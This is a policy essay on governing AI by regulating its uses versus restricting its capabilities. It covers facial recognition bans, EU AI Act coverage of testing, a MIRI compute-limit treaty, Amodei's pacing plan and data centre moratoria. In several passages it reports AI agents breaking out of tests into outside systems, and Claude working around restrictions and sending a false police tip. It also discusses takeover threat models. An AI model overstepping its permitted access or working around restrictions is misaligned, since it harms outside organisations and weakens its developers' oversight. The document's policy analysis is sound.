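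Some officers got around city bans on facial recognition by asking a neighbouring force to run the search, as Douglas MacMillan reported for the Washington Post in *These cities bar facial recognition tech. Police still found ways to access it* (2024). San Francisco police made at least five such requests after the city's ban, none of which produced a match. In Austin, Texas, officers received results from a neighbouring town's police at least 13 times. One Austin officer replied "That's him! Thank you very much", and prosecutors later charged the man in the pictures with assault.

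San Francisco had foreseen this loophole, and its law also forbade departments to use information from anyone else's facial recognition system. A police spokesman admitted that the requests broke the law, but the city did not penalise the department. As with the early factory laws, no enforcer had both the power and the will to punish violations.

The bans probably still reduced police use of facial recognition a lot. Eighteen known searches is few for two large cities over several years, and officers who have to ask another force to run a search will do so less often. But the Post could count only the requests that left a record.

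A private supplier can be a bigger loophole than a neighbouring force. A 2022 New Orleans ordinance allowed police to search only for particular suspects in violent crimes, but the Post reported in 2025 that officers had been getting automatic alerts from a privately run camera network. The police chief had paused the alerts that April. Maine chose a more practical rule in 2021, which allows outside searches within limits. Its police may not run searches themselves, but for serious crimes they can ask the FBI or the state's motor vehicle bureau to run them.

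### Harm during testing and internal work

Police who break a facial recognition ban are using the technology in a way the law covers, but it is much harder for a use rule to prevent harm when nobody chose the harmful use. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A rule on how Australian officials may use AI would not have applied, because no official had decided to use the agent.

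In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One version sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

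These cases count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The two wrote in 2025 that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment, and that a system which took its instructions too literally would fail in less important tasks before anyone trusted it with serious ones. But the agents that broke into outside systems from test environments did damage during the tests themselves. In the argument's favour, the known damage has been small, and in Philadelphia an ordinary defence caught the false tip. *AI is not normal technology* argues more broadly that AI would not be like earlier technologies just because its effects arrived gradually at first. But it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons.

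Developers can also use a model internally for a long time before anyone outside sees it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). A company may never release its best models and instead use them to design their successors. A law that takes effect at the point of sale would not cover this internal use.

### Does the AI Act cover testing?

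Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development from the Act's scope before a model goes on the market or into service. Lawmakers wanted to protect scientific freedom and innovation, according to the preamble. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. But that phrase most naturally means a trial that a company intended to run outside the laboratory, not an agent's unplanned escape from a closed test.

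The Commission is now testing how far the law extends. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The cases concern the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, described earlier, and an Anthropic model that entered the systems of three outside organisations. The requests cover, among other things, whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

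Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission has this power. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said it was "a bit of a stretch" to call an escaped agent a system that somebody had put into service. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply to testing but becomes enforceable when a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Scannell's reading seems closer to the Act's wording, though the official's better fits the purpose of the rules on large-scale harm. Even if the official is right, the Commission could act only after an escape.

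Internal use is a separate problem. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) points out that OpenAI itself reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Andrš argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", which Pistillo thinks could cover a developer's internal use. The Act also applies when people in the EU use a system's output. But it exempts systems that serve only scientific research and development, and a developer might claim this exemption for a model that designs other models.

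Apollo Research, the safety organisation where Pistillo works, interprets the law as applying only once a company deploys a system, internally or externally, so training before that would fall outside it. For models that reach the market, the code of practice calls for developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. California avoided much of this argument by covering internal use in its 2025 law, SB 53, which requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own frontier models.

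### Open models and users out of reach

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run a copy. A developer can withdraw a model that customers use through its website, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Under the new European ban on nudification apps, regulators can remove an app from shops, but the AI Act puts no duties on a person who uses a downloaded image model at home for private purposes. Criminal law has to cover that person instead. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to share fake sexual images without consent, but they have until June 2027 to comply.

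A foreign company with customers in Europe has good reason to obey the Act, since it could lose those customers, but a criminal gang or a hostile government does not. The Act also exempts systems designed only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover some of the most dangerous uses by Europe's own governments.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the spread of open models as an argument against restricting capabilities, but not against regulating use. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, they write that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions could keep dangerous capabilities scarce for a few months at most. But if the model is already on a criminal's computer, a rule on use offers little more than the chance of punishment afterwards. That may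 be enough for crimes the police can solve, but it would not be enough for an attack that kills thousands of people.

### Liability, security duties and stronger defences

Supporters of governing uses have three main replies to these problems. One is to make developers pay for the harm their models cause, including harm during testing. This does not require a regulator to predict the harm. Bot Mutiny reports that a nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the company's agents violated California's computer crime law when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit. Much of that law punishes people who knowingly enter a system without permission, so the case may depend on what the company knew rather than what the agents did.

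The EU's updated product liability rules, which member states have to apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly treat software as a product. They should help people injured by defective AI products. But they cover only products that a company has put on the market, so like the AI Act, they have difficulty reaching unreleased models. Narayanan and Kapoor see other limits to liability, such as the difficulty of proving what caused a harm and the risk of discouraging useful development. A company also cannot fully pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

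Another reply is to make developers keep their models secure while building and testing them. A government could require them to run dangerous tests without internet access, protect the weights from thieves and report escapes quickly. Reporting matters because outsiders may not know which company's agent has entered their systems. The EU's panel of independent experts has warned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. Such duties fill the largest gap in use rules, but they regulate how AI is built. They require inspectors who can enter a laboratory before anything goes wrong, which is well beyond what the case for leaving development alone allows.

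The last reply is to strengthen likely targets. Defences work against open models, foreign criminals and escaped agents alike. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download. Defenders use them too, and often know their own systems better than an attacker does. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, which would help guard against biological attacks whether or not the attacker had used AI.

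These defences help only if somebody builds them in time. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and that governments have done little so far, which they blame on slow policymaking, especially in Washington. They also accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare. Such testing restricts developers only modestly, and the case for it gets stronger the longer hospitals and power companies take to repair their systems.

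## What would a ban or pause on AI capabilities require?

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubt that better defences would come in time. Engineers might eventually secure every power grid against AI hackers, but AI may be able to break in first. Defence against some threats, such as new biological weapons, may stay harder than attack. They therefore want governments to stop companies from building the most capable systems.

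### The case for acting before use

Scher and colleagues mainly fear that a superintelligence with aims of its own would kill everyone or take control for good, and no regulator could then correct the mistake. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These answers are guesses about something that has never happened. But the argument does not depend on an exact figure, because governments already make the nuclear industry guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than one in ten and far less deadly.

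This argument depends on there being a reason to think that developers won't solve the problem as they go. Scher and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour comes out of its training, and that nobody can reliably set its aims or read them afterwards. Developers have not yet stopped users from tricking models into breaking their rules, which ought to be an easier problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks depend on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices can make them "very small". This disagreement divides people who want a halt from people who want a slower pace more than any dispute about treaties does.

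A dangerous model would also be hard to get rid of. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that training a frontier model spreads copies of it across many chips and leaves many saved versions behind. The best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even if a company deleted every copy, it could not prove this to a rival government. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but anyone with the finished weights can run it on a few. Governments therefore have a far better chance of controlling the training of a model than its later use.

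Before a company trains a model, nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers can forecast a model's general strength after the first stage of training. But they cannot tell from that forecast whether the model will be able to design a virus. Barnett warns that governments may find out where the dangerous point was only after a company has passed it.

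Waiting for deployment would also miss harm that begins inside a company, such as agents breaking out of tests or an unreleased model helping to build a stronger one.

The case for a ban or pause applies to systems whose worst failure would be both enormous and permanent, not to ordinary software. Governments would have to identify those systems before they exist.

### The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose

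The United States and China would lead the agreement and sit on its executive council, with other countries joining over time. Members would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone else build it on their territory. Since nobody can recognise a superintelligence in advance, the working rules would limit the computation used in training.

Governments would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and could use only methods on an official list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Further training of an existing model would be limited to 10²³ operations, presumably because companies could otherwise keep improving the models they already had.

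The treaty measures computing power in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. A thousand H100s running at half their top speed would take a little over three weeks to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. That limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many operations to train. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, and they set them low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous.

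Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored data centre. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. At half their maximum speed, 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which training is prohibited. But they would pass 10²² in about two weeks, so inspectors might not notice a small laboratory doing some training that requires approval.

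Governments would first have to find the chips. They would follow sales records, make owners report how many they have, look for buildings that use a lot of electricity, and rely on spies and whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. At first, inspectors would need physical access to data centres to check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips would later make many of these inspections unnecessary.

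Governments would also outlaw research that makes general AI more capable or monitoring easier to evade. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but researchers would otherwise keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same computation. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so officials could interview them. Inspectors would also check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

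Companies could run today's models and develop specialised systems such as software for self-driving cars. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. Barnett, who is also at MIRI, says that in extreme cases this might mean military force.

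### How a limit on computation wears out

Scher and colleagues chose to limit computation because officials can count it. Developers need large numbers of AI chips, which are expensive physical objects. A model's abilities are harder to measure because they appear only during or after training, and tests often miss some of them. More computation generally produces a more capable model if training methods stay the same.

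But methods improve, so the same amount of computation produces more ability each year. Suppose the number of operations needed for a given ability falls to a third every year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use. After three years, it has fallen by a factor of 27. A run of 10²⁴ operations then achieves what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start, nearly seven times as many as DeepSeek-R1 used. The table shows, for this rate and two faster ones, how many operations a run at the start would have needed to match a later run of 10²⁴.

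| Yearly fall in operations needed | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| 60 times | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

Even at the slowest of these rates, governments would have to cut the limit to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years to block the same abilities. They would also have to reduce the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to less than one, because 16 chips could by then finish in under eight weeks a job that once took four years.

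The research ban is meant to slow this erosion, so the calculation shows what would happen if the ban failed, or if governments spent three years negotiating and then adopted the original numbers. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the number of operations needed about sevenfold.

Threefold a year is now the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, which go up to 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the fall at several times a year, possibly ten or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data, not new algorithms. The treaty also restricts data preparation, but an inspector might struggle to tell forbidden data work from routine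 cleaning.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. This does not mean that efficiency is improving seven times faster, because a developer can also reduce loss by using more chips.

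gw (2026) offers a less alarming explanation in *gw's Shortform*, on the online forum LessWrong, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power almost at once. If so, the jump may not continue. But METR, which evaluates AI models, has found that AI help is making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). That kind of help is likely to grow. If the whole speed-up went into efficiency, a threefold yearly fall would become ninefold. The 2026 evidence does not establish a new rate, but a government that planned for a threefold fall would be relying on the most convenient estimate.

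Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using loss to set limits. Each company would promise not to cross an agreed level until it could better understand and monitor its models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR employee calls this better than using compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration.

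Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A company could respect the limit and still make its model much more capable. Loss is also harder to verify from outside than the existence of a data centre, which a satellite can spot, because measuring loss requires access to the model.

### Three ways to restrict capabilities

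A permanent ban, a conditional pause and Amodei's plan would stop different things for different lengths of time.

| | Permanent ban | Conditional pause | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training above a limit | Training above a limit | Use of a new model to improve later ones, and any training that the government blocks |
| For how long | Until governments change the law or treaty | Until they accept that the conditions are met | Perhaps 60 to 90 days for each model, longer if an agency decides |
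| Where | Worldwide | Worldwide | The United States |

A permanent ban would avoid arguments about when AI has become safe enough, and companies would have little reason to keep staff and chips ready for a restart. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no end date either, but chemical weapons have few defenders. A permanent AI ban would give up the benefits of superintelligence even if researchers learned to control it, so governments would probably face growing pressure to withdraw.

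Scher and colleagues would lift their proposed restrictions under certain conditions but leave the details open. Researchers might need a record of several years' success in giving AI the aims its makers intend. Experts would have to agree on methods that work for superintelligence, which an internationally monitored project might then build. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would not count on AI to finish the safety research sooner, because people would first need to trust the AI that did it.

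Even if such conditions were written down, a few stubborn experts could deny for decades that there is a consensus, and a government eager to resume could declare one too early. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, suggests a pause with a fallback. The United States would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

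Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and would slow development instead. Under his proposed law, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block any release, internal deployment or training run that posed an unacceptable risk, but it would have to follow a defined procedure so that officials could not act arbitrarily or in secret.

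Under Amodei's plan, a company that developed a significantly more capable model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. An agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

The waiting period is a use rule, although it applies inside the company that built the model. The power to block training is closer to a capability ban, but officials would use it case by case. They would often have to judge a model before it existed, which is difficult for the same reasons that Scher and colleagues prefer a fixed limit. Lifland expects disputes under any procedure but would still rather have the government make the decisions than the companies.

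A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months, according to a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works. These are middle estimates from a very wide range, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. A company would lose less time if it could avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into several small ones. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which in the model delays the automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of office work by about four weeks.

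In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's view that states should stay free to pass stronger laws and that companies should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. But Mowshowitz thinks the plan assumes that good management and moderate caution can make AI safe enough. If they cannot, a delay of a few months will not help much.

### Objections and replies

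The most common objection to a ban or pause is that rivals would carry on. Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues largely agree that rivals would carry on if one country paused alone. They want a global treaty because they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States paused, and that a deal between only those two countries would last perhaps a couple of years.

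The objection is weaker for a short delay. Mowshowitz reports Amodei's answer that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. American companies also race each other. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run "very substantial" because these companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that bound all of them would reduce the pressure they put on each other, even without China's cooperation.

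A pause could also end in a sudden catch-up. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position. Companies that had gathered chips and ideas during the pause could make several years of progress in a few months. AI might end up no more advanced than it would have been without the pause, but people would have had fewer chances to notice problems along the way. If gw is right about OpenAI, the company's progress in 2026 is a small example of this.

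The research ban would partly address this problem, because fewer new ideas would accumulate during the pause. Chips would still accumulate, since governments would track new ones without stopping their production. Scher and colleagues considered a treaty that dismantled existing chips and their factories, which might leave a country that broke the rules a decade or more away from success. They chose the milder version so that people could keep using current AI. Raising the limit in small steps after the pause would reduce the danger further.

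Critics also fear that a pause would concentrate power. Governments would know where all the large computers were and what AI researchers were working on, and an authoritarian government could abuse that. Scher and colleagues concede this but think having no treaty would be worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and shared international control as safeguards.

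This reply is convincing only to someone who thinks superintelligence may come fairly soon. Anyone who doubts that is weighing guaranteed surveillance against a dictatorship they consider unlikely. The objection is also commercial, since companies that already own the best models could keep selling them, while newcomers could not legally train a competitor.

The lost benefits could be very large. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Scher and colleagues answer that people would keep today's AI and could still develop specialised systems, including medical ones. This would preserve some of the benefits, but nobody knows how much. If Amodei's prediction is even roughly right, many people would die during a halt lasting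 decades whom AI could have saved, and the case for a halt depends on the chance that it would prevent a far greater loss.

Finally, enforcement would be intrusive. Scher and colleagues set the 16-chip limit to spare ordinary people from inspections, and Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But unlike missile inspectors, inspectors enforcing an AI ban would need to interview every leading scientist in the field. Enforcement would also become more intrusive as training became more efficient, and could eventually extend to consumer computers. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring those would be undesirable even if it worked, so they need the research ban to succeed well before it becomes necessary.

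A ban on superintelligence would also have to meet a higher standard than any arms treaty has met. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Most people still regard the treaty as a success because it kept the number of nuclear states low, but a ban on superintelligence would fail if a single country or company built it anyway.

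### How governments could lose the option

People who oppose a halt today might want one later, and Barnett asks whether it would still be possible. *The Closing Window* describes 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It classes five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible.

Smuggling and ordinary sales could spread so many chips that no one could find them all, and governments that expected a ban might stockpile chips in secret. Better algorithms would weaken the limit on training by reducing the computation needed. Distributed training would also weaken it, because a developer could combine many small clusters, each below the legal size. Companies and smaller groups are still publishing research on how to do this efficiently.

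Politics could also rule out a ban or pause. Businesses and armies may come to depend on AI, and AI companies will have more money for lobbying. A war between the United States and China would make a joint agreement almost unthinkable. Barnett considers lobbying and a refusal to accept inspections reversible because governments can change their minds, but knowledge of an efficient training method can't be taken back once it spreads.

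Creating a dangerous model is another nearly irreversible step, after which governments would have to monitor the use of AI as well as its training, including on clusters of just a few chips. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes one that substantially helps developers build a catastrophic successor. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI could not yet build its successors alone, but METR's finding suggests that it already helps a great deal. If today's models meet Barnett's definition, or soon will, governments could no longer safely let people use existing AI freely. Scher and colleagues assumed in 2025 that they could, so their treaty would lose one of its most attractive parts.

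Barnett recommends several measures that would not commit anyone to a halt. Governments could require new chips to report their location, keep chip-making equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections, and pay for research into monitoring methods. They could also make AI companies report new capabilities and incidents, protect whistleblowers, and exchange information with China. Someone who rejects a pause, as Amodei does, could support much of this, because slowing AI training, like halting it, requires a government to know about it.

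These measures have drawbacks. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large cloud companies. That would make the chips easier to find, but universities and start-ups would depend on a handful of suppliers, some of which sell their own AI models.

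## What have campaigns to restrict AI achieved so far?

No government is known to have stopped a company from training a more capable AI model. Members of the US Congress have proposed letting officials block dangerous models, but none of their proposals has become law. Campaigners have had more success restricting data centres. In 2026 New York State paused permits for large data centres, and voters in dozens of American communities chose to limit them.

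### The letters of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked governments to impose its six-month pause if AI companies did not agree to one quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no company announced a pause. Google was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, that spring. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, had just set up a new AI company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. OpenAI was roughly doing what the letter asked, but it had already planned to, and Altman criticised the letter for lacking technical detail.

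The letter's secondary demands had more success for a while. One was that governments track the most capable systems, and in October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The letter probably helped bring the subject to politicians' attention, though ChatGPT's sudden popularity would have done that anyway.

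The institute's October 2025 statement against building superintelligence attracted more than 100,000 signatures and an unusually wide range of supporters, from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the Trump ally Steve Bannon. No government has adopted the prohibition it called for.

### The employees' letter and OpenAI's two halts

The next important letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, was published on 28 July 2026. In it, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The next day, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324.

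The employees asked for much less than the campaigners of 2023 did. They did not ask anyone to stop, so a company could endorse the letter without changing its plans. OpenAI endorsed it in a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying it expected the world to need a slower pace "at some point in the future".

In September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The employees had wanted international cooperation, but such talks are still far from providing tools to slow development.

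OpenAI first halted training after its models broke into Hugging Face, a break-in the company revealed on 21 July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The article was published on 30 July, so Altman was presumably describing the two-week halt that the company announced on 18 August.

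In a second, broader halt, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists the changes OpenAI made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and a model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff.

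Both halts followed failures of OpenAI's own containment and were not concessions to campaigners. The employees' letter may have made it easier to stop, since OpenAI's chief scientist had signed it and would have found it awkward to oppose a short pause. But this is a guess, and Altman's explanation is simpler. OpenAI also decided itself when to resume, and it can change its new rules whenever it likes.

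### New York's moratorium

Campaigners can claim much more credit for New York's moratorium on data centres. *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul ruled out a "flat-out moratorium" in May. State lawmakers passed a strict bill on 4 June, and on 14 July Hochul signed an executive order imposing a milder pause. *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026), by the law firm Phillips Lytle, attributes the order to discussions between Hochul and the legislature after the bill passed.

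The order stops one state agency, the Department of Environmental Conservation, from issuing certain permits to data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. Fifty megawatts can supply about 45,000 homes. A developer cannot avoid the limit by dividing a project among neighbouring plots, because the order counts them as one site. The order does not affect permits from local governments or applications that the department had already judged complete. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the order also exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including Empire AI, the state's AI research consortium.

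Legally, the moratorium has no fixed end date. The order keeps it in force until another state agency finishes studying how data centres affect electricity demand, water, air quality and noise. People usually describe it as lasting a year, and the governor's press release, reproduced in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, says "up to one year", but a slow study could prolong it.

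Hochul has been open about wanting data centres on better terms. The state's guidance suggests that developers provide communities with benefits worth $1 million per megawatt, or $50 million for the smallest data centre the order covers. Hochul also wants data centres to supply their own power or pay extra for it. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers the order to the legislature's bill. This suggests that the industry can accept the order, though the group was only comparing it with the bill.

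The legislature's bill would apply to data centres of 20 megawatts or more, with some duties starting at lower levels. The centres would have to generate their own energy, partly from renewable sources. As of 2 December the bill had not yet reached Governor Hochul, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (2026). She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it.

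No other state has gone as far, although at least 15 were considering a ban or moratorium in October. MultiState, a firm that tracks state laws, reported that Maine's legislature passed a pause that would have lasted until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had long courted the industry, paused new grid connections until the state completed an audit.

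### The November votes

The legal scholar Aziz Huq writes in *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* that voters rejected new data centres in 46 of 47 local referendums. The total is correct. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 referendums held on 3 November, of which 40 favoured limits. The other six took place earlier in 2026, and all favoured limits.

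Many of these votes did not reject a data centre. The table groups the 41 November results by what voters decided.

| What voters decided on 3 November | Number of votes |
|---|---|
| Passed a full or partial ban | 17 |
| Passed a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Passed another binding limit, such as zoning or a requirement for voter approval | 5 |
| Defeated a binding measure that would have helped developers | 6 |
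| Opposed data centres in a non-binding vote | 9 |
| Defeated a proposed limit | 1 |

Almost half of the votes produced a ban or moratorium, and 11 of the 17 bans were in Ohio. Some partial bans cover only large data centres. Nine votes had no legal force. Voters defeated only one measure, a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres, in Harwood, North Dakota. The three moratoria were all in Maine, where towns adopted six-month moratoria after the governor had refused to impose one statewide.

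The result of 46 out of 47 does not come from a random sample of American towns, because most places hold a referendum on data centres only if somebody has proposed building one or residents are worried enough to organise. The votes are good evidence that opponents usually win once they get a measure on the ballot, but weaker evidence about places that never held a vote, including those that already have data centres and depend on the taxes.

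### Were projects cancelled, delayed or moved?

Local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Delayed projects probably account for most of that value. Data Center Watch, a tracking project run by an AI security company, estimated that opponents had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion by March 2025.

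The figures for New York are harder to interpret. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) valued the halted work at $10 billion. Hochul spoke of 30 pending applications, and requests in May to connect data centres to the state's grid totalled nearly 12 gigawatts. But developers often apply in several places and build in only one, so some of these projects would never have gone ahead. Even $10 billion is less than 2 per cent of the roughly $650 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to invest in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure.

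Local opposition has led some developers to change their plans for data centres. Microsoft dropped a plan for Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, and said it would look for another site nearby. In August 2025 Tucson's city council refused to annex the site of a data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have let the developer use city water. The developer kept the site and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water. Opponents failed to stop the project, but those worried about water got a good part of what they wanted.

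Companies have also made broader concessions. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates that cover the cost of supplying its data centres and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. In March, several large technology companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the power their data centres need. These promises are voluntary, but campaigners concerned about electricity bills can at least check them against what utilities charge.

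It is too early to say whether New York's moratorium has led any developers to cancel projects there. Those who still expect to build in the state in 2027 have only been delayed, and any who have moved to another state may not say why.

### Are these campaigns about AI?

Most of the public arguments concern electricity, water and land. Huq lists water use, the grid and noise as the main local concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution. The New York order covers all large buildings full of servers, whether or not they are used for AI. It includes a building that only stores films but exempts a research institute that trains AI models.

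Another interpretation, from Brookings, is that the disputes over land have become a proxy for anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life. This is plausible, because residents of a small town can vote on a data centre but not on the training of an AI model. Some national campaigners make the connection directly, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who called in December 2025 for a nationwide moratorium on data centres to give democracy time to catch up with AI.

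One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask what would satisfy campaigners. Those worried about bills should accept a data centre that pays for its own power, while those worried about AI would still object. Opponents in the same town probably include both, and a ban suits both. They may disagree if developers offer to cover all the local costs.

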